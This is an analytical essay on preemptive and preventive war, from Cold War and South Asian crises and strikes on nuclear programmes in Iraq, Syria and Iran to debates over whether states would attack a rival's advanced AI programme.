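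Pakistan had little to gain by striking first. India was planning a limited attack with missiles and aircraft, and Pakistan could not have destroyed enough of them to prevent it. Pakistan lost little of its ability to respond by waiting, and its pilots shot down Indian aircraft on the first night. A first strike would also have undermined Pakistan's claim to be the victim and might have provoked a much larger attack from India, whose army was stronger.

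This restraint was limited. India and Pakistan both used force in 2019 and 2025, and each time the fighting escalated before it stopped. But it began with Indian reprisals for attacks on Indians, not with either government trying to strike first.

### Four explanations compared

The table shows the role each explanation most likely played. The documentary evidence is much better for 1962 and 1973 than for the recent crises in South Asia, where the entries are largely inference.

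| Case | Price of being the aggressor | Doubt that the enemy would attack | Fear of retaliation | Little military gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel, 1973 | Main reason | Minor | Minor | Contributed |
| United States, 1962 | Contributed | Contributed | Main reason | Contributed: some missiles might survive |
| False alarms, 1979–83 | No visible role | Main reason | Made waiting safer | Contributed |
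| Pakistan, 2025 | Probably contributed | Minor | Probably important | Probably important |

Only the Israeli case comes close to showing a government that was nearly certain of attack, saw a real advantage in striking first and still decided against it. It is the best evidence that leaders can resist a strong temptation to strike. The false alarms are better evidence that such temptations are rare, because people seldom trust a warning enough to act on it.

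Different developments could also remove each of these reasons for restraint. Better intelligence would reduce doubts about an enemy's intentions, but it would not have changed Meir's mind unless Washington had shared it. A weapon that could reliably destroy an enemy's nuclear forces would weaken the fear of retaliation and increase the military gain from striking first. Striking first might still lose a government its allies' support, though a government that expected to win quickly and completely might care less about that.

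### Whether past restraint is a safe guide

These cases cannot show what share of dangerous crises ended peacefully. They are well known partly because they were alarming and ended without nuclear war, and nobody has a full list of the others.

The fear of a first strike may have prevented many first strikes by leading governments to take precautions. During the Cuban crisis, messages between Washington and Moscow could take many hours, so the two governments set up a hotline in 1963. India and Pakistan agreed in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear facilities, and both superpowers spent heavily on missiles that could survive an attack. If these precautions worked, the record reflects how often preemption occurs among governments that have prepared against it. The danger could be greater in the first years of a new weapon, before its owners have learned what precautions they need.

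Governments may also avoid the crises they expect to be most dangerous. After 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union mostly confronted each other through allies and weaker states. In 2025 India said it had avoided Pakistani military sites in its first attack, to keep the conflict limited. The crises we can study may therefore be the ones leaders thought they could control. If a new technology pushed states into crises they would otherwise have avoided, those crises might end in preemption more often than past ones did.

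If an all-out nuclear war had killed everyone, nobody would be left to study it, so any historian will find no such war in the past, however likely it was. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) makes this argument mainly about natural disasters such as asteroid impacts, and concludes that the historical record can make us underestimate the risk of events that would have prevented our existence.

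Suppose five past crises all carried the same risk of killing everyone, and we think that risk was equally likely to be 1% or 50%. Humanity would survive all five about 95% of the time if the risk were 1%, and about 3% of the time if it were 50%. Since humanity did survive, ordinary reasoning favours the 1% figure by about 30 to 1. According to the shadow argument, we cannot use the record to judge which risk is right, because anyone able to look back was bound to find that humanity had survived.

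Teruji Thomas argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024) that the historical record is not biased in this way. Humanity could have died out, and if the risk had been 50% in each crisis, it almost certainly would have. Our survival is therefore evidence that the risk was lower. The anthropic shadow argument leaves out this evidence because it takes our survival as given.

Even if the shadow argument is correct, it applies to few of the events discussed here. A nuclear war in 1962 or 1983 would have killed vast numbers of people but would probably have left survivors who could record how it began. A smaller nuclear strike, or an Israeli air raid in 1973, would have left many more survivors. The argument therefore cannot explain why the record contains no preemptive nuclear attack of any size.

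## How often states attack to stop a rival's growing power

Preventive motives have played a part in far more wars than fear of an imminent attack has. Levy writes in *Preventive War* that historians have found these motives in many decisions for war over nearly three thousand years. His examples since 1900 include Japan's attacks on Russia in 1904 and on the United States in 1941, and Israel's invasion of Egypt in 1956. Lindley counts about 23 preemptive and preventive wars in total, and most of them would be preventive if, as Reiter found, only three wars were preemptive.

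### How strong the motive must be

Levy's examples and Reiter's count are not directly comparable. Reiter counted a war only if fear of attack was its main cause, whereas in many of Levy's examples the preventive motive was one of several.

Levy thinks the label "preventive war" would best fit a war that the preventive motive was enough to cause by itself, but he can think of no such war. Israel might not have attacked Egypt in 1956 if Egypt had not been about to grow stronger, but other conditions were also necessary. He therefore prefers to describe prevention as a motive or a strategy. When he calls a war preventive, he means that this motive was its primary cause, which is close to Reiter's standard for preemption.

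The total also depends on what the attacker must fear losing. Levy counts only a decline in military power relative to a rival. Other scholars include a loss of status. The historian Paul Schroeder, in an essay published alongside Levy's, includes wars fought to rescue a collapsing international order. Levy objects that such broad definitions put too many different causes under one name.

*Preemption in Iraq*, a paper from the Washington defence institute CSBA, argued for attacking Saddam Hussein but described preventive wars as "relatively rare in history". Such wars can be rare even if the motive for them is common, because states are always rising and declining, usually without war. Britain did not fight the United States when the Americans overtook it at the end of the nineteenth century. In 1936 Britain and France let German troops march into the Rhineland, although Germany was much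 weaker than it would be three years later. The political scientist Scott Silverstone argues that British leaders doubted an attack would solve the problem and feared it would leave Europe with an unstable peace.

### Gradual and sudden shifts in power

Most statistical research on power shifts measures power by the size of armies, economies and populations, which usually change slowly. Levy points out that several governments went to war over more abrupt changes. Japan in 1904 feared the completion of the Trans-Siberian Railway, which would let Russia send far more troops to East Asia. Israel in 1956 feared the effect of a large sale of Czech weapons to Egypt. The standard data from the Correlates of War project, which Lindley also used, do not adequately capture either change, and they would also miss a technological breakthrough.

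Levy gives two reasons why fast shifts may be more dangerous than slow ones. A declining state has less time to arm, find allies or reach a settlement. Its leaders also seldom know how far the rival will rise, and they may judge this by how fast it is rising. He expects permanent shifts to be more dangerous than temporary ones, and shifts between two dominant powers to be more dangerous than shifts in a world with several, where a declining state can find allies more easily. These are hypotheses, and Levy says researchers still need to find out which kinds of shift frighten governments most.

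Nuclear weapons programmes are the best-documented sudden shifts in power. Unlike population growth, they also give an attacker a specific target that it may be able to bomb, such as a rival's only reactor.

### Osirak and al-Kibar

Israel was worried about Iraq's nuclear programme well before it bombed the Osirak reactor in June 1981. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* reports that Israel proposed a joint attack to Iran in 1977. Iran's government was not interested, but Iranian aircraft bombed the reactor in September 1980, days after Iraq invaded Iran, and caused little damage. The Israeli raid destroyed the reactor and killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. Prime Minister Menachem Begin said that Saddam would otherwise have built several bombs and brought about another Holocaust.

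In September 2007, Israeli aircraft destroyed a reactor that Syria was building at al-Kibar with North Korean help. Prime Minister Ehud Olmert had first asked President George W. Bush to bomb it. Bush was sure the air force could do it but expected "severe blowback" from an unannounced attack on a sovereign country. Israel did not publicly admit the raid for more than ten years. Few governments condemned it, and Syria did not retaliate.

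Lists of wars leave out both raids, so they understate how often states use force for preventive reasons.

### The attacks on Iran

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear and military sites on 13 June 2025. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said Iran could have a nuclear weapon within a year and perhaps within months. This was a preventive argument, because having a weapon would not have meant that Iran was about to use it. The United States joined in and bombed the nuclear sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. Iran fired missiles at Israel and at an American base in Qatar, and the fighting stopped after twelve days.

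On 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, on a much larger scale. They killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran attacked American allies across the region and blocked shipping through the Strait of Hormuz. The war has killed at least 8,000 people, according to The New Arab's *UN unable to inspect Iran nuclear sites after US-Israeli attacks*. An April ceasefire broke down in July, and American and Iranian forces were still exchanging attacks in mid-November, according to JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026).

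The attackers' explanations mixed preemption with prevention. President Donald Trump said the aim was to eliminate "imminent threats", while Netanyahu spoke of an existential threat, according to The Indian Express' *The status of Iran’s nuclear programme*. Reuters' *Rubio says planned Israeli action against Iran prompted US strikes* (2026) reports that Israel's defence minister called the attack pre-emptive. But an American official told reporters there was no imminent nuclear weapons threat, according to the Arms Control Association.

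On 2 March, Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, said the threat was imminent because Israel was about to attack Iran, and Iran would then "immediately come after us" (ABC News, *Rubio says US struck Iran fearing it would retaliate for Israeli attack*, 2026). He said the United States would suffer fewer casualties by striking first.

If American leaders reasoned this way, their attack was preemptive. Israel's attack would still have been preventive, but it could have given the United States a preemptive reason to join. However, the United States was planning the campaign with Israel, so it was hardly responding to a danger outside its control. An article in Just Security's *Israel and the United States at War (2025-2026 Operations)* rejects Rubio's legal claim as "not credible". According to Fortune (2026), American officials told congressional staff that intelligence did not suggest Iran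 was preparing to strike first.

By November, Rubio was defending the war in preventive terms. He said victory meant that Iran could never have a nuclear weapon, and he praised Trump for not leaving the problem to the next president, according to JNS's *Iran says IAEA can’t resume inspections until US military threat removed*. Levy had identified the temptation to leave such problems to a successor as a reason democracies might avoid preventive war, since leaders face the political consequences of a war themselves but can leave the risks of delay to whoever follows them.

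### The Soviet Union and China

The United States had much stronger reasons to attack the Soviet Union in the late 1940s than Israel had to attack Syria. The Soviet Union was its main rival, and until August 1949 only the United States had nuclear weapons. Some American officers and officials argued for attacking while this advantage lasted. In 1950 the secretary of the navy, Francis Matthews, publicly suggested starting a war to compel peace, and the Truman administration disowned the idea.

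NSC-68, a US government strategy paper from 1950, argued against a preventive attack on the Soviet Union. It said that an atomic attack would do great damage but probably would not make the Soviet Union surrender, and that the Soviet army could still overrun most of Europe and Asia. It added that many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant. President Dwight Eisenhower's administration reconsidered preventive war and formally ruled it out in 1954.

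American leaders also had less time than they thought. In July 1949 the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) expected the first Soviet nuclear test in mid-1951, but it took place in August 1949. A government relying on this estimate to attack at the last safe moment would have been almost two years too late.

President John F. Kennedy gave more serious thought to attacking China's nuclear programme. According to Fuhrmann, the options included tactical nuclear weapons and sabotage by agents from Taiwan. Kennedy's officials sounded out the Soviet Union about joint action in 1963, without success. In September 1964, President Lyndon Johnson's advisers decided they would rather let China test a bomb than make an unprovoked attack. China tested one the next month. The United States held back partly because it thought the military consequences of an attack would be too severe.

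The Soviet Union considered bombing China's nuclear facilities in 1969, after fighting on their border. By then China had nuclear weapons of its own.

### How often consideration led to attack

Fuhrmann describes several other plans that governments dropped.

| Possible attacker and target | When | A reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union and South Africa | 1970s | Washington did not agree to help |
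| India and Pakistan | 1982–87 | India feared international condemnation |
| United States and North Korea | 1994 | The military costs looked too high, and diplomacy produced a deal |
| United States and Syria | 2007 | Bush feared the political reaction |

Fuhrmann's survey contains 11 pairs of potential attacker and target, each counted once, in which leaders or influential officials considered an attack while the two states were not at war with each other but did not carry it out. Israel attacked Iraq and Syria, and Israel and the United States have since attacked Iran. So 4 of 15 pairs, or about a quarter, ended in an attack. The true share is probably lower, because some abandoned plans are still secret. The figure also depends heavily on one country's behavior, since Israel made or joined all of these attacks.

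Other totals differ because researchers use different criteria for which attacks to count. Fuhrmann finds more than a dozen attacks since 1941 on the nuclear facilities of states without nuclear weapons, but most took place during wars such as the Iran-Iraq War. In the Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer counts arguably three campaigns up to 2011 aimed specifically at a nuclear programme, including the Allied attacks on a heavy-water plant in occupied Norway. American missile strikes on Iraqi facilities in 1993 and 1998 are hard to classify as attacks in either peacetime or full-scale war.

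The most systematic study is *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010). Fuhrmann and Kreps collected all the cases they could find between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, another's nuclear facilities, and tested what made this more likely. They found three factors: a history of violent conflict between the two states, a highly autocratic government in the country with the programme, and conflicting foreign policies.

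The estimated effect of past violence was 2.845, with a standard error of 1.006. An estimate that large would be unlikely to arise by chance, but the 95% interval runs from about 0.9 to 4.8, so the study gives much stronger evidence that past violence has an effect than of how large the effect is. Other researchers later reproduced the estimate from the same data and code, which confirms the calculation but does not show that the pattern holds for newer cases.

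In *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012) thought an attack less likely than press coverage implied, because neither Israel nor the United States had fought an open war with Iran and because Iran had spread its facilities over many sites. The first condition had changed by June 2025, since Israel and Iran had attacked each other directly in April and October 2024. Iran's facilities were still spread over many sites when Israel and the United States attacked that month.

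### Whether the strikes worked

According to Reiter (2006) in *Preventive War and Its Alternatives*, limited strikes on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes have generally failed to delay them much. Some programmes were not close to producing weapons. Germany's wartime nuclear project would probably have failed even if the Allies had left the Norwegian heavy-water plant alone. Other states had prepared for an attack. In 1991, American and allied forces made nearly 1,000 air and missile strikes on Iraqi weapons facilities. The strikes generally hit their targets, but the attackers did not know about many of the sites.

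Reiter disputes even that the Osirak raid succeeded. The reactor was badly suited to making plutonium, and French technicians and international inspectors would probably have noticed if Iraq had tried. After the raid, Saddam released a leading nuclear scientist from prison, told him to build a bomb quickly, and increased the programme's staff and funds more than fifteenfold. Braut-Hegghammer agrees that the raid made Iraq more determined, and writes that Iraq was on the threshold of a nuclear weapons capability when the 1991 war interrupted the programme.

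Fuhrmann and Kreps are more positive about some past strikes. They note that France, which had built Osirak, refused to help Iraq's nuclear programme after the raid. This might have slowed Saddam's new programme, even if he wanted a bomb more than before. This disagreement is hard to settle because nobody can observe what Iraq would have done without the raid.

Braut-Hegghammer suggests that the effect of an attack depends on how advanced the target's nuclear programme is. A state that has barely begun may decide that rebuilding is too expensive, while one that has mastered the technology can rebuild quickly and has a new reason to want a deterrent. Syria, which bulldozed the ruins of its reactor, fits the first prediction. In 2011 Braut-Hegghammer cited Iran as a state that an attack might push towards a bomb.

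It is too early to say whether she was right. Before the June 2025 attack, Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, which is close to weapons grade. That could be enough for as many as ten bombs, according to Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile*. Iran International's *Majority of Iran’s highly enriched uranium likely still at Isfahan site* (2026) reports that Rafael Grossi, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), thought in April 2026 that most of the highly enriched uranium was still at Isfahan, but his inspectors could not check. In November, Iran told the agency that inspections would not resume while the United States threatened to attack.

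The bombing also prevented an inspection that might have answered some of the attackers' questions. On 12 June 2025, Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors were due to visit on 13 June, but Israel attacked that day. *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile* (Weiss, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was.

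### Attacking without proof

Debs and Monteiro show that a rational government might attack a weapons programme that does not exist. A weaker state has little reason to start a programme that its rival is sure to see and attack. But if it has a chance of finishing its weapon in secret, it may be tempted to try. The rival knows this, so finding no programme doesn't prove that there is none.

Suppose country A thinks there is a 50% chance that country B is secretly building a bomb, and A's spies would discover half of all such programmes. If they find nothing, the chance that B is building one falls only to a third. Suppose also that an attack would reliably stop B and would do A a quarter of the harm that B getting the bomb would do. Waiting would, on average, do A a third of that harm, so A does better by attacking. But two out of three attacks made after spies find nothing would hit a country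 with no programme.

B cannot avoid this danger simply by staying unarmed, because A cannot see that B is unarmed. A cannot settle on a fixed rule either. B would have more reason to build in secret if A never attacked without proof. If A always attacked, B would gain nothing by building, and A would then have no reason to attack. In Debs and Monteiro's model, B, the weaker state, therefore sometimes builds a weapon, and A sometimes attacks without knowing whether B has built one.

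They also conclude that the more effective preventive war is, the more likely it is to hit a state that is not arming. Their main example is the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Saddam had no nuclear, biological or chemical weapons programme by then, but the United States could not be certain of that, and it expected to win easily. The model does not show that the invasion was wise. American leaders could have underestimated the cost of the war. They could also have overestimated the chance that Iraq was arming, as Reiter's account of the poor intelligence suggests they did.

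### Why some programmes were spared

A history of violence between two countries helps explain whether one considers attacking the other. Israel did not attack Algeria's nuclear programme, and Fuhrmann thinks this was partly because the two countries had never fought a major war. But past violence cannot explain why the United States did not attack the programme of North Korea, which it had fought from 1950 to 1953, or why India did not attack Pakistan's.

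The targets' ability to hit back seems to matter more in those cases. North Korea had thousands of artillery pieces and rockets, many within range of Seoul. The Soviet Union could have overrun western Europe. Iraq, by contrast, was at war with Iran when Israel bombed Osirak, and Syria was far weaker than Israel. Iraq and Syria each had one main facility that an attacker could destroy in a single raid. Fuhrmann's survey includes no peacetime attack on the nuclear facilities of a country that already had nuclear weapons, although governments considered several.

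But the statistical evidence doesn't support this explanation. Fuhrmann and Kreps (2009), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, found that neither the prospect of military retaliation nor fear of international condemnation deterred states from attacking nuclear programmes. States accepted serious consequences if they felt threatened enough. However, the study covered only targets without nuclear weapons, so it could not test whether the threat of nuclear retaliation deters attacks. It also had few attacks to study, so it could easily have missed a real effect.

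Some ability to retaliate does not always prevent an attack. Iran had a large missile force and could close the Strait of Hormuz. The threat of retaliation had protected it for years, but Israel and the United States attacked it anyway. They may have come to think they could withstand the damage. Michael Eisenstadt of the Washington Institute for Near East Policy wrote before the June 2025 attack that many Israelis saw Iran's weakness at the time as a unique opportunity.

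A country that wants nuclear weapons for protection is therefore in the most danger while it is still building them. North Korea got through this period and tested its first bomb in 2006. Nobody has attacked its nuclear facilities since.

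## Would states attack a rival's AI programme?

Iraq, Syria and Iran suffered attacks on their nuclear programmes before they had a bomb. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect states to treat AI in a similar way, sabotaging any rival's bid for an AI monopoly. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War stand-off in which neither superpower could expect to survive a nuclear attack on the other.

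The sabotage could range from covert cyberattacks to missile strikes on data centres, the buildings full of computer chips where companies train and run AI systems. Hendrycks and his co-authors think such sabotage would be fairly easy, and that MAIM already describes the position of the leading AI powers. They also recommend strengthening MAIM because they consider it the safest realistic way to manage the arrival of superintelligence, though someone could accept their prediction and still reject that advice.

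### The case that rivals would attack

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) start from the argument that the United States should race to build ASI. People who make this argument usually assume that ASI would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care above all about survival. Katzke and Futerman point out that if both assumptions are true, China and Russia would see an American ASI project as a threat to their existence and might fight to stop it. They do not defend the assumptions themselves.

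To be decisive, ASI would have to improve military power too quickly for other states to keep up. It would also have to overcome nuclear deterrence. A state that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent permanently would have a reason to act while it still had one.

An all-out nuclear war would be as bad for the attacker as American dominance, but a government might think it could keep a smaller attack from escalating. It could attack data centres and chip factories with cyberattacks, conventional weapons or even tactical nuclear weapons. It would be counting on the United States to respond with restraint, since neither side would want a nuclear exchange. Katzke and Futerman suggest that non-nuclear weapons could make an attack more likely, because the attacker would expect milder retaliation.

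They see few ways for the United States to race without a serious risk of war. Its rivals might not understand what ASI could do, but then they would not be racing, and the United States would have less reason to race. The United States might try to hide the project, but its electricity use, supply chains and researchers would probably give it away. Or China might hold back from attacking because it thought it could win the race, but then the race would be so close that neither side could risk slowing down for safety.

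A rival that could steal the results of American research would have less need to attack. Better security would make theft harder, but might leave the rival with an attack as its only way to keep up. Tighter security could also make an attack easier if the United States moved all its work to a few heavily guarded sites.

Fearon's commitment problem helps explain why the two countries might not settle the matter peacefully. China might accept an American ASI if it could be sure of keeping its independence and sharing in the new wealth. But even if the United States promised both, nobody could force it to keep its word once it had a decisive advantage.

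In the long-run model used earlier, holding everything at stake is worth 10 if it lasts forever and 1 if it lasts a single year. Suppose a state has an even chance of winning a war this year and no chance in any later year. Fighting now is worth 5 minus the state's losses from the war, while waiting is worth at most 1, so the state does better by fighting if its losses are below 4. A limited war might keep losses below that level, but a nuclear war almost certainly would not. The case for expecting an attack therefore depends heavily on the attacker's confidence that the war would stay limited.

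### Delaney's estimate

Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, breaks the MAIM prediction into three claims and estimates how likely each is if the ones before it are true. For simplicity, he assumes that the United States is the leader and China the attacker, but he notes that Russia may have more reason to attack because it cannot otherwise compete in AI.

| Claim | Delaney's estimate | A reason to believe it | A reason to doubt it |
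|---|---|---|---|
| China expects to lose its government or its place as a great power if only the United States has ASI | 70% | A small lead could grow quickly once AI takes over AI research | Even an early ASI might not be able to disable every Chinese nuclear weapon |
| China acts, and delays American AI by at least six months | 60% | China would not trust the United States to leave it alone | China would fear escalation |
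| The United States backs down rather than risk a world war | 60% | Americans care more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominance | American leaders might think China was bluffing |

Multiplying the three estimates gives a probability of about 25% that the whole MAIM prediction comes true. This is not the probability of war, because China could cause the six-month delay with cyberattacks or by hiring criminals to cut cables. Delaney thinks China is much more likely to use such methods than missiles.

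His figures also imply a 42% chance that China causes a six-month delay, whether or not the United States backs down. In about 17% of all cases, China causes the delay and the United States does not back down. War would be most likely in those cases, although the United States might repair the damage and carry on.

These estimates are one researcher's judgements. Lowering each by ten percentage points would reduce the result to 15%, and raising each by ten would increase it to 39%. The likelihoods of the claims also depend on one another. China, for instance, would be less likely to attack if it expected the United States to fight back.

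### Whether leaders would believe it in time

Rendall and colleagues think that policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction because nobody has seen it yet. They also find little public sign that China is trying to build it before the United States does. Delaney adds that many influential people in China doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. A government with these views would see no reason to risk a war.

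But those views could change quickly. Rendall and colleagues suggest that AI may already have begun to speed up its own development, since AI coding tools now do much of the engineering behind new systems. They think an attack would be especially likely if a rival's AI were clearly improving itself rapidly. Delaney expects China to follow American progress closely through espionage but to find the consequences of that progress much harder to predict.

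Warning leaders about powerful AI might therefore make an attack more likely. The newsletter Import AI describes this as a trap for people who work on AI policy. They can explain to governments how much AI might change the world, or keep quiet and hope that powerful AI somehow brings stability.

The speed of AI progress also affects the risk of an attack. Rivals could keep up with slow progress and would have little to fear, while extremely fast progress might end the race before they noticed. Delaney thinks a transition lasting months or years would probably give the leader a decisive advantage and still give China time to respond.

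Even then, China might not know when to act. The United States could keep adding chips and training larger models without ever taking a step that clearly justified an attack. *Promoting Stability* objects to MAIM on similar grounds, arguing that no obvious threshold exists and that intelligence about a rival's progress would be too unreliable to justify starting a war.

Delaney replies that a vague threat can still deter. Russia does not know exactly what would make a NATO country shoot down one of its aircraft, but it is probably more careful than it would be if it knew nobody would shoot. This is a good reason to think the United States might hold back, but a weaker reason to expect China to attack, because a government with no clear deadline can always wait another month.

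### AI and nuclear programmes as targets

| | Nuclear weapons programme | Advanced AI programme |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Some facilities are distinctive, but states have hidden others | Large data centres are easy to find, but it is hard to see what they are doing |
| Concentration | One main site in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007; many sites in Iran | Disputed: much of the computing power is in large data centres, but there may be hundreds of targets |
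| Recovery | Rebuilding a reactor takes years, but scientists keep their knowledge | Replacing chips is slow, but copying a finished model is easy |
| Retaliation | No target of a peacetime attack has had nuclear weapons | The United States and China both have them |

Satellites can show how large a data centre is, but not which programs it is running or how capable they are. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than aircraft or missiles, and that tests of what it can do are often inaccurate. The first Soviet nuclear test came well before the CIA expected it, but an atomic explosion is at least unmistakable, whereas a rival might train a dangerous AI system without anything visible happening.

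Data centres also have many peaceful uses. Katzke and Futerman think an ASI project would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and largely separate from the rest of the economy, but Delaney sees AI infrastructure as closely tied to economic and military power, so that an attack on it might look like an attack on the whole country. Delaney's description fits the present better, because private companies lead AI development and sell their systems to the public. It might fit less well if a government moved its most advanced work into a separate secret project.

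Writers also disagree about how many sites an attacker would have to hit. Delaney describes computing power as very centralised and relatively easy to destroy. But *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* says that each country has hundreds of AI-related targets, and neither could destroy the other's without nuclear weapons. Both could be right if a few sites hold much of the computing power and many smaller ones could continue the work. If a country doubles its computing power every year, an attack that destroys half of it sets the country back by only about a year.

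Delaying a rival's AI programme helps the attacker only if it can use the time. Suppose the United States is 12 months ahead of China, and a Chinese attack delays the US programme by six months. The United States is still six months ahead and now has a strong reason to retaliate. To benefit, China would need to cause a longer delay, catch up unusually fast or use the six months to negotiate a joint slowdown. Delaney thinks that if China were frightened enough to attack, it would probably agree to limit its own AI.

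The target could also make itself harder to attack the next time by moving its chips underground or spreading the training of a model across many locations. Delaney expects this to take a lot of time and money, which would slow the leader down. He also suggests that China could plant hidden code in American models, or merely claim to have done so, to make the American armed forces afraid to rely on them. This might reduce the military value of an AI programme without a physical attack.

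Past strikes on nuclear programmes often caused only short delays and may have made Iraq more determined to get nuclear weapons. AI could be even harder to set back for long. An attacker would have to destroy every copy of a finished model, and Rendall and colleagues expect that better methods will eventually let developers build ASI on widely available hardware. However, a nuclear explosion high above the United States could damage electronics and power grids across the country. Delaney thinks that could delay AI by years, but it would also be a nuclear attack on the whole country.

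### Whether leaders would accept the risk

Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. The history of nuclear programmes supports their doubt. In perhaps the closest precedent, the Soviet Union decided not to bomb China's nuclear facilities in 1969, when both countries already had nuclear weapons.

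But they also point out that the United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, and think a government might do the same to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. The comparison supports only part of their argument. Kennedy accepted some risk of nuclear war, but chose a blockade to limit it. The Soviet missiles were also in Cuba, whereas an attack on an AI programme would probably hit the rival's own territory.

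Whether an attack makes sense depends heavily on what leaders believe. Suppose a government considers nuclear war and domination by its rival equally bad. It thinks there is a 50% chance that the rival will build ASI first, a 50% chance that ASI would then be decisive, and a 40% chance that the rival would use it to destroy the government's independence. By its estimate, the chance of domination is 10%. An attack that would halve this chance makes sense only if the chance of it causing nuclear war is below about 5%.

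If the government thought domination was 80% likely, the same attack would make sense even with a 65% chance of nuclear war. Few leaders would decide so mechanically, but a very frightened government could clearly accept risks that would otherwise seem absurd. It would also have to be confident that the attack would work. If the attack reduced the chance of domination by only a tenth, from 80% to 72%, the government should not accept more than about a 29% chance of nuclear war.

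The attacks governments would find easiest to order may also be the least effective. Delaney notes that cyberattacks are already a normal part of international rivalry, while missile strikes on another country's civilian AI companies are far outside it. Rendall and colleagues doubt that cyberattacks alone would be enough. If the cyberattacks failed, the attacker could give up or try something more violent. Delaney thinks starting with small attacks would leave time for negotiation, but it could also gradually draw both countries into a war neither would have chosen to start.

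An attack becomes more plausible if the two countries are already fighting. This fits the record of nuclear programmes, since most attacks on the nuclear facilities of states without nuclear weapons took place during wars. Delaney observes that strikes on American data centres would seem less outlandish after a war broke out over Taiwan. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would increase the danger of a crisis there turning into war. AI programmes may be in more danger from a war that starts for another reason than from a surprise attack in peacetime.

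### RAND's view of preventive attack

In a RAND working paper, Burdette and Demelash set out variables that affect the pressure for preventive war and apply them to three scenarios. They assume rapid progress towards AGI, without assessing whether this is technically possible, and ask how governments would respond. They conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. A closely related study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusion.

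RAND's judgement and Delaney's 25% may conflict less than they seem to. Delaney's estimate includes cyberattacks and sabotage, while Burdette and Demelash write about war. Someone could think that China would probably interfere with American data centres but that the two countries would probably not fight.

RAND also finds that states would be more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. A state that already had AGI would know from experience what the technology could do, and might have better means of attacking. Hendrycks and his co-authors, however, worry mainly about a lagging state attacking the leader.

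The peacetime strikes on nuclear programmes fit RAND's conclusion. Israel and the United States had nuclear weapons when they attacked, while Iraq, Syria and Iran did not. But the United States did not attack the Soviet Union in the 1940s to protect its nuclear monopoly. States with a nuclear monopoly over a rival seem to attack mainly when the rival is weak.

Lindley found that frightened attackers were on average much weaker than their targets, which gives some support to the opposite fear, that a lagging state might attack a stronger AI power. But the wars Lindley studied go back to 1816, and for most of that time an attacker did not have to worry about nuclear retaliation.

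### What AI writers mean by preemption

A preemptive attack is one made because the enemy is about to strike, but writers on AI often use "preemption" differently. Katzke and Futerman call a strike on an ASI project preemptive because it would come before the ASI was finished. In the "suicide region" model of the AI race, published in 2025, preemption means deploying an AI system before a rival does, which involves no attack.

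A race of this kind can still resemble Schelling's game. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which two states get 10 each if both refrain from building ASI and 1 each if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Both do best if both refrain, but if one is sure to race, the other should race too. With these payoffs, a state should refrain unless it thinks its rival is more than about 89% likely to race. If racing alone were worth 9 instead of 2, the threshold would fall to 50%.

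The rarity of preemptive wars does not show that states would avoid an AI race. Starting a research programme does not require a government to kill anyone or explain a war to its allies. The government can also stop the programme later, but it could not undo a missile strike. The same mutual fear might therefore lead to many races and very few attacks.

The writers who discuss attacks on AI programmes make little use of the rarity of preemptive war. Delaney comes closest when he notes that nuclear deterrence has so far prevented major direct conflict between nuclear-armed rivals. This evidence is useful but covers less than a century and few pairs of countries. The claim also holds only for major conflict, since the Soviet Union and China fought on their border in 1969 and India and Pakistan fought in 2025.

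Rendall and colleagues use history to argue the other way, writing that states which feared a rival's decisive advantage have resorted to preventive war. That is true, but they do not compare those wars with the occasions when states felt the same fear and held back. Katzke and Futerman mostly reason from what a rational government would do. They also cite a war game about a race to advanced AI in which the losing players regularly went to war. Players do not risk their own cities, so the game is weak evidence of what real governments would do.

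Reiter's count does not cover preventive attacks, but some of the reasons leaders refrained from preemption would also apply to an attack on an AI programme. A government would still have reason to doubt its intelligence reports, fear retaliation and worry about its allies' reactions.

### How a leading state could reassure its rivals

Patell and Guest propose a strategy they call restraint, in which the United States would reduce the risk of attack by showing that it would not use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival. The United States would not have to give up its lead. They argue that restraint would serve American interests because a war with a major power would be very damaging even if the United States won.

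American promises could help even if rivals only partly believed them. In the earlier calculation, the government thought there was a 40% chance that a dominant rival would destroy its independence. If American promises reduced this to 20%, the overall chance of losing its independence would fall from 10% to 5%. The government should then attack only if the chance of nuclear war was below about 2.5%, instead of 5%. Rivals might also expect to catch up eventually, so the promises might only have to hold for a limited time.

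But Patell and Guest see two serious obstacles. A penalty that would matter to the United States today might seem trivial once AI had made it far richer and more powerful. American intentions could also change, either because a new president took office or because overwhelming power changed the aims of the people who held it.

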